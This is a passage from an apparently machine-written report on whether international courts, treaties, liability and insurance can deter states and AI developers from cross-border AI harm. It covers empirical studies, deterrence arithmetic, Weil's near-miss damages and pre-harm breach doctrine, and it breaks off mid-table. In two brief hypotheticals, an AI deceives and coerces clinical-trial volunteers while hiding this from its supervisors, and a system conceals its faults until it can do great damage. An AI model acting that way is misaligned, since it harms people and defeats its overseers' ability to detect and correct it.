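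The comparison with other policies can't rule out every alternative explanation. Activists may bring cases on the issues where opinion is already changing fastest. If so, those laws would have changed sooner than others even without a ruling.

It is also unclear how much of the effect is deterrence. Some governments may have changed their laws to avoid becoming the next defendant, while others may have agreed with the court or been compelled by their own judges. Ireland and Cyprus are discouraging examples. In 1981 the court ruled against Northern Ireland's ban on sex between men. Ireland had a similar ban and could expect to lose a similar case, but it kept the ban until 1993, five years after losing its own case. Cyprus repealed its ban in 1998, also five years after it lost. Both governments were nearly certain to lose in Strasbourg, but losing had few consequences for them.

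An ICJ judgment about one country's AI supervision might influence a government that had not yet settled its own policy. It would probably have less influence in a country that had built its economic strategy around light regulation. American judges could not easily use it, because ICJ judgments have no automatic force in their courts.

### The International Criminal Court and killings of civilians

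Research on deterrence in the strict sense mostly concerns the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. According to Dancy (2024), some scholars think international criminal law partly deters atrocities, others doubt that it deters any, and a third group thinks it may increase violence.

The main statistical study is Jo and Simmons (2016), *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* It covers 101 states that had experienced a civil war since 1945, and 264 rebel groups, from 1989 to 2011. Jo and Simmons used a dataset built from media reports to count the civilians whom government forces or rebels deliberately killed each year. They then estimated how these counts changed when a state joined the ICC, when the court's prosecutor became more active, and when a state improved its own laws on these crimes. They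 controlled for factors such as the type of government and whether a civil war was under way.

| Change | Killings by governments, per 100 otherwise expected | Killings by rebels, per 100 otherwise expected |
|---|---|---|
| The state joins the ICC | 53 | About 171 |
| The prosecutor takes one more action a year | 57 | About 89 |
| Domestic law improves by one step on a four-point scale | 61 | No clear effect |

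The figures for rebels come from a correction by Jo and Simmons (2017), who reran that part of the analysis after another researcher, Michael Broache, found duplicate records. The results for governments did not change. But the benefit of the prosecutor's actions against rebels became only marginally statistically significant, and a state's membership now appeared to be associated with more killing by rebels, contrary to the theory.

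Of the results in these studies, the estimate for governments that joined the ICC comes closest to evidence of deterrence. By 2011, 52 of the states had joined, but the court had taken up full cases in only a handful of them, so most of the estimated fall can't be due to governments obeying its orders.

The biggest weakness is that states choose whether to join. A government already turning away from violence may join for that reason, in which case killings would have fallen anyway. Jo and Simmons got much the same results when they compared members with similar non-members, but they acknowledge that this can't remove unmeasured differences. They also treated missing figures in the dataset as zero killings.

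Fear of prison may not be the main deterrent either. Jo and Simmons distinguish it from fear of informal consequences, such as losing foreign aid or public support. Joining the court had a much weaker effect on governments that received no aid. This suggests that the United States and China would be harder to deter, since neither depends on foreign aid.

More recent findings are mixed. Just Security's *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars* (2025) concludes that the ICC seems to reduce atrocities overall. But it cites a 2023 study by McAllister in which the court deterred rebels better than governments, the reverse of what Jo and Simmons found. It also cites a study by Broache and Kore that found no effect on sexual violence. The author's research on 48 countries found that ICC involvement can prolong a civil war when leaders do not expect punishment at home, because peace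 would expose them to arrest.

Threats of prosecution can also put civilians at greater risk. In Darfur, the first ICC warrants coincided with a more than five-fold rise in civilian deaths, according to LSE (2021), though later ICC action seems to have reduced the violence. Sudan was refusing to cooperate, and China was ready to veto any intervention. Kim (2026) argues in *Double Bound* that rebels may attack civilians to gain bargaining power when legal pressure blocks their ways out of a war.

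*Without an army* offers a related explanation for why indictments sometimes work. Armed groups linked to an indicted person hold back because they believe, sometimes wrongly, that restraint will lessen the consequences for them. *Searching for Deterrence at the International Criminal Court* also finds that the ICC can help prevent violence, though not through its power to punish.

The ICC also gives governments a reason to act first, because it takes a case only if the country concerned is unwilling or unable to deal with it. Political Science Now's *Forcing War Criminals to Face Justice at Home* describes research by Genevieve Bates finding that this rule led governments and rebels to include domestic trials in peace deals. Due diligence creates a similar incentive, since a home state that supervises its developers properly has a complete defence. That incentive is much weaker if the government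 doubts that anyone could bring a claim against it.

### Treaties with and without enforcement

Treaties might still change what states do even if the courts that apply them have limited effects. In a 2022 review, Steven Hoffman and co-authors examined 224 studies that measured treaties' effects and statistically analysed the 82 better ones. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises the results for policymakers. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable benefit on average, and some may have done harm.

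In the review, only enforcement appeared to make treaties outside trade and finance work better. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no apparent difference. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier defines enforcement as the possibility of a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other legal authority. Poirier and Hoffman give financial penalties and expulsion as examples. A clause that only lets one state take another to the ICJ looks closer to a complaint procedure, because the ICJ can't punish a state that ignores it.

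The finding on enforcement rests on very few treaties. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that two of the five environmental treaties in the review had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. Those two are therefore the only examples of enforcement outside trade and finance, and something else they had in common could explain their results.

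The method has other limits. To combine studies of subjects as different as child labour and air pollution, the researchers converted each result into a score for the strength of the statistical evidence, which can't show how large the effect was. A treaty may also have had a benefit that the studies did not detect, especially if nearly every state joined it, because few non-members remain for comparison. Nearly every state has joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which had the worst result in the review.

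The review gives some reason to prefer an AI treaty with penalties over one like the Council of Europe's AI convention, which relies on reports and consultation. It also found weaker effects for treaties negotiated by more countries. An agreement among only the home states of frontier developers might therefore work better than a global one, though the countries most likely to suffer harm would have no say in it.

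### How governments respond to the risk of being sued

Sceptics can explain most of these results without crediting courts with much influence. They argue that states join treaties that suit them, obey judgments they find acceptable and ignore the rest. Posner and Yoo describe tribunals as simple problem-solving devices that do not transform what states want. On this view, the ICC results would mostly reflect which governments joined, and trade treaties would work because both sides profit from trade and can retaliate.

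Others argue that law influences states more through reputation and the routines of government than through penalties. Helfer and Slaughter think an independent court makes a state's promises more credible because it raises the chance that others will detect a violation and recognise it as one. A state with a record of violations then finds it harder to get new agreements. Reputation would do little to make states supervise AI companies, since outsiders rarely see how a government inspects a company, and few countries could realistically stop dealing with the United States or China.

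Government routines may matter more. Suppose the ICJ rules that a state must act promptly on written warnings about a dangerous product. A legal adviser in A's government tells the AI regulator about the ruling, the regulator sets a deadline for reviewing incident reports, and inspectors learn to meet it. A few years later, they meet the deadline because it is part of the job, whether or not anyone still fears a claim. Lawyers call this internalisation. Helfer and Voeten's finding about national courts fits this account, as does the fall in killings when states improved their own criminal laws. The treaty review also found larger effects when a treaty was signed than when it took legal force, which suggests that negotiation may change officials' thinking before any court is involved.

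But legal advisers can also protect a government by keeping it out of court. The United States, France, Britain and Canada have all withdrawn or narrowed their optional clause declarations. In 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on ICC judges and the chief prosecutor over investigations of American and Israeli officials. These governments clearly considered the risk of legal action, but they responded by making a case less likely or attacking the court, which is easier than changing the conduct that might lead to a case.

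Both accounts are probably partly right. The sceptics are more convincing about powerful states in disputes that matter to them, while the internalisation account is more convincing about officials who have no strong reason to resist. For example, a regulator might well adopt a court's standard for handling incident reports even if its government refused to be sued over a model release.

### Why the evidence transfers poorly to AI

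None of these studies measured whether the prospect of an interstate claim makes a government supervise private companies more carefully. Jo and Simmons come closest to measuring deterrence, but they studied the ICC, which can imprison leaders for deliberate killing, whereas a state facing a claim over AI would risk having to pay compensation for careless supervision, probably years later.

Most of the governments in the more encouraging studies had also accepted the jurisdiction of the court studied. Every member of the Council of Europe is subject to the European Court of Human Rights, and the fall in government killings occurred among states that had joined the ICC. The United States and China have not joined the ICC, and neither accepts the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction.

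The conduct in these studies was also easier to observe than weak supervision of an AI developer. A researcher can read a country's laws on sexuality and estimate how many civilians its army kills each year. Weak supervision may leave no trace until a model causes harm, and even then the cause may be unclear.

No study covers rare catastrophes, and one based on counting them would be close to impossible. Suppose each home state has a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in any year, and fear of claims halves it. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 4,700 country-years of data from states that feared claims and as many from states that did not. With four home states in each group, collecting the data would take nearly 1,200 years. Jo and Simmons had about 2,300 country-years in total, and they studied mass killing, which is much more common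 than the catastrophes assumed here.

Smaller, more frequent events would be easier to study. Researchers could measure how quickly governments act when another state reports a cyberattack from their territory, and compare governments that call due diligence binding with those that don't. They could also check whether regulators change their inspections after a foreign government threatens a claim. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether governments that respond well to ordinary incidents would also prevent a rare disaster.

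## Deterrence theory when the harm cannot be undone

Where studies are lacking, theory can still suggest how strongly the prospect of a claim should affect a government. Economists usually start from the expected sanction, which is the size of a penalty multiplied by the chance of bearing it. A driver with a one-in-ten chance of getting a $200 fine for speeding faces an expected sanction of $20. State A could likewise compare the cost of a new rule for its AI developers with how much the rule would reduce what it expects to pay other countries.

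If A expected to pay for all the harm its carelessness caused abroad, it would have a reason to take any precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented, and nobody would have to tell it which precautions those were. This is the main attraction of ex post responsibility, meaning legal consequences that follow a breach or harm.

### When rules beforehand work better

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared the two approaches within a single country and identified four conditions that determine which is better. Liability is better when the people who run an activity understand its dangers better than officials do, because it lets them choose their own precautions. It also tends to cost less to run because, as Shavell (2012) later showed, courts examine conduct only after harm occurs, while regulators must check it whether or not harm occurs. Regulation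 is better when those who cause harm could not pay for all the damage or might never be sued. In a working-paper version, Shavell (1983) concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to face direct constraints.

Between states, liability means that B brings a claim against A after the harm. The nearest equivalent of regulation is a treaty that sets out in advance which tests A must require and lets outsiders check compliance. Liability has some advantages, since A knows far more about its developers than international inspectors would, and claims between states are too rare to cost much. But A will probably never face a claim, and it could not or would not pay for the worst harm. The larger the harm, the less likely A is to pay for it, so the case for setting rules beforehand is strongest for the largest risks.

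No such treaty exists, so for now the choice is between a weak sanction and none. Claims could also be useful alongside a treaty. Shavell found in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that combining regulation and liability is generally best, because regulators know too little about the risks, and liability alone deters too little.

### The judgment-proof problem

A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything it owes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might similarly build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and spend too little on its safety.

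Suppose that x is what a company spends on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, L is the loss and y is the company's assets. The best level of care for society as a whole minimises:

x + p(x) × L

A company that cares only about its average outcome, and can lose no more than y, minimises:

x + p(x) × y

Society wants the company to keep spending on care until one more dollar would reduce expected losses by exactly one dollar. If the company's assets are a tenth of the loss it could cause, it stops when one more dollar would still reduce expected losses by ten dollars. If its assets are small enough, it takes no care at all.

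One remedy Shavell discusses is extending liability to someone who has more money than the injurer and can control them, as when the law makes employers pay for accidents their employees cause. Posner and Sykes (2007) argue in *An Economic Analysis of State and Individual Responsibility Under International Law* that state responsibility follows a similar logic. This is a good economic reason to pursue the home state, since A has far more money than most companies and can order a developer to run tests, but it works only if A expects to pay.

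*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes defendants who cannot pay from defendants who escape suit, which researchers have often treated as the same problem. Inability to pay weakens deterrence only when the harm exceeds the defendant's means, while a lack of jurisdiction weakens it for harm of any size. The difference matters a great deal for states. The United States could easily pay for the damage to B's hospitals, but it doesn't have to answer the claim.

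### A $100 billion example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an AI-enabled attack, much larger than the one on the hospitals, causes $100 billion of harm outside A, and the injured states sue. Each probability in the table assumes that the claim has survived the previous steps.

| Step | Assumed chance or factor | Expected liability so far |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign harm | | $100 billion |
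| A court has jurisdiction | 0.1 | $10 billion |
| It finds that A breached its duty | 0.3 | $3 billion |
| It finds that the breach caused the harm | 0.3 | $900 million |
| A pays | 0.5 | $450 million |
| Payment comes after ten years, discounted at 5 per cent a year | 0.61 | $276 million |

A's expected liability is about $276 million, or 0.28 per cent of the harm. In Shavell's terms, a government that thought only about liability would stop spending on care at a point where another dollar would still save other countries $362.

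Suppose a new rule would lower the chance of the attack by one percentage point. That is worth $1 billion to other countries, but it would reduce A's expected liability by only about $2.8 million. A would therefore require a test that cost $2 million but would not set up an inspectorate that cost $50 million, even though other countries would gain 20 times that much.

Some of the assumptions favour the claimants. The United States and China accept so little jurisdiction that 0.01 might be more realistic than 0.1, which would reduce the expected liability to about $28 million. The example also assumes that the injured states sue and that the court awards the full loss. If the court awarded only 3 per cent, roughly the share of its claim that the Democratic Republic of the Congo got from Uganda, the expected liability would be about $8 million, even with the original 0.1.

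### Which barrier matters most

The next table removes one barrier at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Expected liability | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $276 million | 0.28% |
| Jurisdiction is certain | $2.76 billion | 2.8% |
| Breach is certain | $921 million | 0.92% |
| Causation is certain | $921 million | 0.92% |
| Payment is certain | $553 million | 0.55% |
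| Payment is immediate | $450 million | 0.45% |
| Everything except jurisdiction is certain, and payment is immediate | $10 billion | 10% |

Jurisdiction is the barrier least likely to be overcome, so removing it would most increase the share of the harm that A expects to bear. A compromissory clause in an AI treaty would therefore help more than any other single reform. But even if jurisdiction were certain, A would expect to bear less than 3 per cent of the harm, because the other barriers would remain.

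The barriers also affect each other. Posner and Yoo's figures suggest that states obey rulings less often when they did not agree to the particular case. If so, giving courts jurisdiction more often could make states less likely to pay.

Due diligence depends on fault, which helps somewhat. Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under a negligence rule, since someone who takes proper care escapes liability entirely. Suppose better supervision would cut the chance of the attack from 5 per cent to 4. If A were liable for the attack however careful it had been, the improvement would save it 1 per cent of $276 million, or $2.8 million. If proper supervision is a complete defence, A saves the whole 5 per cent, or about $14 million. But A has to know what counts as proper supervision, and there is hardly any agreed standard for AI models.

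### When no claimant or court is left

Liability can deter irreversible harm. The patients' deaths are permanent, but a court could still make A pay for them, and A could want to avoid paying. Deterrence weakens when the harm is so large that A would not pay for it.

If A would never pay more than $100 billion, its expected liability for a $10 trillion attack is still $276 million, or 0.0028 per cent of the harm. Some of the harm would be permanent, but states and courts would survive, and a better treaty or a larger fund could strengthen A's incentive to prevent such an attack.

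The expected sanction also depends on the chance that, after the harm, someone can still bring a claim and a court can still decide it. If a catastrophe left no functioning claimant or court, that chance would be zero, and so would the expected sanction, however large the penalty on paper. Better evidence, faster judges and wider jurisdiction would not change this. If only the injured state were destroyed, another state might be able to sue under a treaty whose duties are owed to all its parties, so the expected sanction might be slightly above zero.

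Liability could even push a government towards the wrong precautions. Lowering the chance of the $100 billion attack by one percentage point cuts A's expected liability by $2.8 million, while lowering the chance of human extinction by the same amount doesn't cut it at all. This matters less if the same measures reduce both risks.

A catastrophe on that scale would probably destroy A too, which gives it a much stronger reason to take care than any award of damages would. A may still take too little care because its officials think the risk is tiny or fear falling behind a rival, but larger damages would not change that belief or that fear. Liability to other states is more useful when the harm falls mostly abroad. If an accident would cost A and its neighbours $100 billion each, a purely self-interested A would give its own loss 362 times as much weight as theirs.

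### Taxpayers, officials and the company

The example treats A as a single decision-maker who loses money when A pays, but the money comes from taxpayers, probably under a later government. If A is the United States, the federal government collects $276 million in about half an hour.

In *Making Government Pay*, Levinson (2000) argues that governments respond to political incentives rather than market ones. If so, the expected sanction in dollars poorly predicts what officials will do. An award could still hurt them politically, because it uses money that voters would rather spend on something else and gives the opposition a scandal. Some of this political damage would occur as soon as B publicly accused A, even if no court had jurisdiction. But the accusation could also make A's government more popular at home if the government presented itself as defending a successful national company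 against foreigners.

The company decides how carefully to test its model, and an award against A costs the company nothing unless A passes the cost on. A could fine the company, tax it or demand reimbursement, but ten years later the company might not exist. Charging a fee in advance would be more reliable. Suppose the $100 billion attack had a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year. Covering A's own expected liability would take a fee of about $2.8 million a year, which a frontier developer would hardly notice, whereas covering the expected foreign harm would take $1 billion a year.

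### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed a way to deter catastrophes whose damages nobody could pay. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that such catastrophes account for most of the expected harm from AI. Weil's summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, points out that nobody can sue after human extinction. Weil would therefore have courts use punitive damages to make a company pay for the risk earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm that shows how much worse things could have been. Weil would also apply strict liability, under which victims need not prove carelessness.

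*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that has trouble finding volunteers for a clinical trial, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, which is split among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million as well as $100,000 in compensation.

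This calculation holds only if the company expects a near miss. If only one in ten such deployments produced one, the company would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be ten times larger to cover the full risk. If the system concealed its faults until it could do enormous damage, there would be no near miss and therefore no award. Weil accepts that the proposal works badly if developers expect few warning shots.

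Companies might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil, replying to a reader who raised this sort of concern, said the size of the award should depend heavily on how closely the smaller harm is linked to the catastrophic risk.

American law would have to change too. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The punitive award in the clinical trial is 200 times the compensation. Weil thinks the change is more likely to come through legislation.

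### Critics and the later version

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks, and do so before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can learn from how a particular system failed. Weil adds that strict liability gives companies a reason to look for new safety measures, while regulation is better at making them adopt known ones. This seems a fair point about AI, where the known measures are imperfect. But a jury that has seen one deceptive clinical trial would have little basis for choosing 0.2 per cent over 0.02 per cent, and that choice would change the award by $1.8 billion.

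*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) makes a similar criticism. Trout expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely, and doubts that smaller harms linked to catastrophic risks will be easy to find. Developers would also get only a noisy signal about what to fix, and some might decide that spending on good lawyers was safer than spending on safety work.

Weil has since put more emphasis on insurance. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes requiring developers to insure the harms that private capital can cover. Insurers would then inspect developers and charge more for dangerous practices, because their own money would be at stake. Weil concedes that premiums would not reflect the most extreme risks, since an insurer could not pay for those either. For those risks, Weil still proposes near-miss damages, alongside cost-sharing among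 developers and government support.

Weil expects insurance to reduce extreme risks indirectly, because precautions against lesser harms often help prevent extreme ones too. Weil's example is a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which safeguards were weak and containment failed. The same failures could lead to much greater harm.

Others are less optimistic about insurers. A post from the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers are unlikely to model the most significant AI risks accurately or to make developers reduce them. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers appear ready to exclude some or all uses of AI from business policies. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave potential victims worse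 off if it raised the cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety was worth. Weil's proposal depends on liability as well as insurance. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that never has to pay for harm has little to insure.

### Could near-miss damages work between states?

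Weil tries to solve the problem of harm too large to pay for. A state facing a $10 trillion claim has the same problem as a company facing one it cannot pay, so applying the idea to states seems natural. But A's main advantage over B is that it can usually avoid being sued, even in small cases, which Weil's idea does not address.

To make A expect to pay for all the harm in the $100 billion example, a court would have to multiply the award by about 362. That comes to $36 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year, so A would not pay it.

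The difficulty remains even when the court starts from a smaller harm. Suppose the original attack on B's hospitals revealed a 0.2 per cent risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe abroad. Weil's method would add $2 billion to the award. With the same chances as before, A would expect to pay only $5.5 million of that, so a court would have to charge $724 billion to make up for all the obstacles. A smaller claim might be easier to collect, but even if payment were certain and immediate, the court would still have to multiply the award by 111.

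International courts could not do any of this under present law, because they award compensation and not punitive damages. But states can agree to penalties by treaty. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it complied with an order about its judges, and the European Commission later deducted the money from Poland's EU funding. The United States and China are not part of any such arrangement, and it is hard to see why either would join one for AI.

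In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) calls liability a weak tool for influencing governments, whose officials care more about political consequences than economic costs.

A near miss could still help B, more modestly, as evidence. If A had ignored a small incident involving the same model, B could more easily prove fault after a later, larger one. Raising the chance of proving a breach from 0.3 to 0.8 would increase A's expected liability in the example from $276 million to $737 million, with no change in the law.

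### Insurance and funds for cross-border harm

It may be easier to make companies pay foreign victims than to make states pay. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, has published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable and stop them from shifting the cost to others by contract. Foreign victims would also need an American court to hear their case. In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. A federal judge in New York sent the victims' claims back to India, where the company settled for $470 million.

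Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments in such cases, but doubts that it is practical. Under such a treaty, B's hospitals could sue the developer in B's courts and collect from its assets in A. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments would probably not be enough, because for deaths and physical damage it generally covers judgments from the country where the defendant acted, and the developer would have released its model in A.

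Compulsory insurance would make more money available to victims, but not nearly enough in the worst cases. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimates that one company can insure at most about $20 billion commercially, a fifth of the harm in the example. Existing policies almost always exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, so they might not cover a large cyberattack. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, favours requiring major developers to insure catastrophic risks through a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together.

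Requiring liability insurance could make AI developers less careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can see how careful their customers are, and to reduce it if they can't. An insurer could probably check who has access to a model's weights, but would find it harder to tell how seriously engineers take a worrying test result.

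A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make all frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage beyond what the responsible company could pay, giving them a reason to watch one another. The same post cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than the companies could pay together. An American law also could not easily make Chinese developers share this liability.

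The nuclear industry offers a model in which companies and the state share the cost of accidents. Under the American system, created in 1957, operators buy private insurance up to a limit, and the federal government originally covered losses above it. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues for a similar approach to AI, in which the developer alone is liable, without proof of fault, up to a cap. Weil objects that a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but leaves developers with too little reason to prevent the largest accidents. Weil adds that regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody yet knows how to do that for arbitrarily capable AI.

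A treaty on nuclear accidents among several western European countries goes further by committing states to pay. The plant's operator covers at least the first €700 million, the country where the plant is located contributes up to €500 million more, and all the member states together contribute up to another €300 million. These sums are small compared with the harm a nuclear accident can do. But if an AI treaty made A and its company pay just $1 billion, promptly and without proof of fault, that would be more than three times A's expected liability in the $100 billion example.

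*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) compares several such schemes for cross-border AI harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an international programme compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault, even in countries with weak courts. Tran warns that under a publicly funded scheme for AI, taxpayers could cover the losses while companies keep the profits. Tran does not propose a specific institution because the political obstacles are so large. The countries whose developers cause most of the risk would also have to contribute most of the money.

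A fund can pay only surviving victims, so it cannot deter harm that would leave no one to make a claim. A fee charged in advance avoids this problem. Trout's 2024 proposal would charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on how likely various disasters are. Experts and developers would estimate the risks in a survey that rewards honest answers, and the money could pay for safety research. The nuclear programme's fees did much less to encourage care because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output.

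For a $10 trillion disaster, the fee would be $1 billion if the survey put the chance at one in 10,000, but $10 million if it put the chance at one in a million. Experts' estimates of the worst AI risks differ by at least a hundredfold, and a government would also have to decide what price to put on human extinction. A would set the fee for its own developers, and unless a treaty required otherwise, it could leave deaths in B out of the calculation.

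## Whether a state can be held in breach before harm occurs

A fund or an advance fee would need a new law or treaty. B could also try to rely on A's existing duty, claiming that A is already in breach because it supervises its developers carelessly, even though nobody has been harmed yet. B would have no losses to recover, but it could ask a court to declare the breach and order A to end it. B would also be suing while both it and the court still exist, whereas one or both might not survive the worst catastrophes.

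### Duties that depend on an event

If state A lets a company release a dangerous AI model untested in March, and criminals use it against state B's hospitals in October, the date of A's breach depends on how the law words A's duty.

| A's duty | When A breaks it | If the attack never comes |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee that no such attack happens | October, however careful A was | No breach |
| Take care to prevent the attack, with no breach unless it happens | October, if A was careless | No breach |
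| Supervise developers with reasonable care | March or earlier | Breach |
| Make companies test dangerous models before release | March | Breach |

Due diligence never requires a state to guarantee that harm won't occur, so lawyers disagree only about whether carelessness is a breach before any harm occurs. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility give some support to each side. Article 14 provides that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. But the Commission's commentary gives the example of a treaty that requires states to enact a uniform law. A state that fails to enact it is in breach, and the other parties need not show any damage. In 1978 the Commission provisionally adopted a stricter rule, under which a state could breach a duty to prevent an event only if the event happened, but it dropped that rule before finishing the articles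 in 2001.

### The 2007 rule on genocide and the Myanmar judgment

In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ held that the duty to prevent genocide begins as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. From then on, the state must use whatever means it has that are likely to deter the suspected perpetrators. But the Court, relying on Article 14, held that a state breaks the duty only once genocide begins, so a state that did nothing is not responsible if genocide never begins.

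Under the same rule, if a government ignored a developer's alarming test results for two years, it would have had a duty to act the whole time, but B could not have held it responsible until the hospitals lost their systems.

The International Court of Justice's 2026 judgment may have changed this. It deals with the duty to prevent genocide in paragraphs 471 to 488 and, according to Pavlopoulos, recognises that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide. If a serious risk is enough even when no genocide follows, the Court has abandoned its 2007 condition. Much less has changed if genocide must still follow and the risk only determines when a state's inaction starts to count.

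The outcome for Myanmar was the same on either reading, because the majority had found that genocide took place, which would have put Myanmar in breach under the 2007 rule too. A judge who doubted that Myanmar's forces intended genocide, but thought a serious risk was enough, could have voted against Myanmar on prevention alone, though apparently none of the six dissenters did.

The Court's order on legislation is easier to apply before any harm occurs because, as the IIMM reports, it was meant to end ongoing violations. A state is in breach for as long as it lacks the laws its treaty requires, whether or not anyone commits genocide. If an AI treaty required each party to license frontier models by a certain date, B could complain the day after another party missed the deadline.

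### Whether the argument works outside genocide

The ICJ confined its 2007 judgment to genocide, but it took the rule on timing from the general law of state responsibility, so A would certainly cite it.

B's best reply probably comes from a 2011 advisory opinion by a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea on states that sponsor private companies to mine the ocean floor. These states must supervise the companies with due diligence. The law of the sea convention makes them liable only if their failure causes damage, but the chamber described this as an exception. It wrote that under customary law a state can be responsible even if its failure causes no material damage.

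Human rights bodies have gone further. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that a state may violate the right to life by exposing people to a foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated its residents' rights by regulating greenhouse gas emissions inadequately, partly because it had never set a national carbon budget. The court judged whether a regulatory system was adequate, much as B would want a court to do for AI.

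Those rulings help people inside the state more than people abroad. On the day of the Swiss judgment, the court refused to hear young Portuguese applicants' complaints against 32 other countries because the applicants were not within those countries' jurisdiction. B's patients would face the same objection. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has taken a wider view of cross-border harm, but the United States has never accepted that court's jurisdiction.

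B has a respectable argument that careless supervision is a breach in itself. That view fits an obligation of conduct better than the 2007 rule does, because the quality of A's supervision in March doesn't depend on what criminals do in October. But no international court has yet held one state responsible to another for supervising a private industry carelessly when no harm followed.

### Duties to assess, notify and consult

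A breach is easier to establish before harm occurs if the duty consists of definite steps. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, a state should authorise risky activities in advance and base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state should notify the states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their reply before authorising the activity. The states should then consult on how to reduce the risk. If the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead without the affected states' agreement, as long as it takes their interests into account.

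To prove a breach of one of these duties, B would only have to show that A had skipped a required step. B would not have to show what a careful government would have done about the model, or that the model harmed anyone.

In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment where a proposed industrial activity may do significant harm across a border. The court found that Uruguay had breached its duties to notify and negotiate with Argentina, even though Argentina could not prove pollution. Argentina asked for the mill to be dismantled, but the court considered that inappropriate for a purely procedural breach, since Uruguay could have built the mill once the negotiation period had ended.

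The ICJ reached a similar result in 2015, in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Costa Rica had built a road beside Nicaragua's San Juan River without first assessing the effects. It pleaded an emergency, but the Court unanimously found a breach. Nicaragua failed to prove that sediment from the road had significantly harmed the river, and it received only a declaration. In the other case, Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua had dredged the river without a proper assessment. The Court found no breach of the duty to assess, because the dredging had posed no risk of significant harm across the border.

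The road case is good authority for the idea that a state can break international law by failing to check for a danger, even if nobody proves that the danger was real. It also shows that such a claim may achieve little, because the road was already there, as a model would be if B learned of it only after its release.

These duties would be weaker still in an AI case. The ICJ stated them for physical harm to the environment. It also left each state to decide what an assessment must contain, so A might satisfy the duty by approving a developer's own safety report. The Commission's articles let A withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, which could cover most of what B wanted to know. Notification would also be difficult. A model that anyone can use online could affect almost every country, so A would have to inform nearly 200 governments, and a detailed account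 of what the model can do might help attackers.

Even a thin assessment could help B after an attack, as a written record of what A knew before the release.

### How quickly a court can intervene

A court can also order provisional measures while a case is pending. In 2001 the ICJ settled a long dispute by ruling that its provisional measures are binding, and it gives requests for them priority over its other work.

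In its 2020 order against Myanmar, the International Court of Justice explained the conditions for ordering provisional measures. The claimant's basis for jurisdiction must look sound at first sight, though the judges need not be certain of it. The rights the claimant wants to protect must be plausible, and the measures must be linked to those rights. The rights must also face a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment.

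| Case | What the claimant wanted | Days from request to order | Order | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
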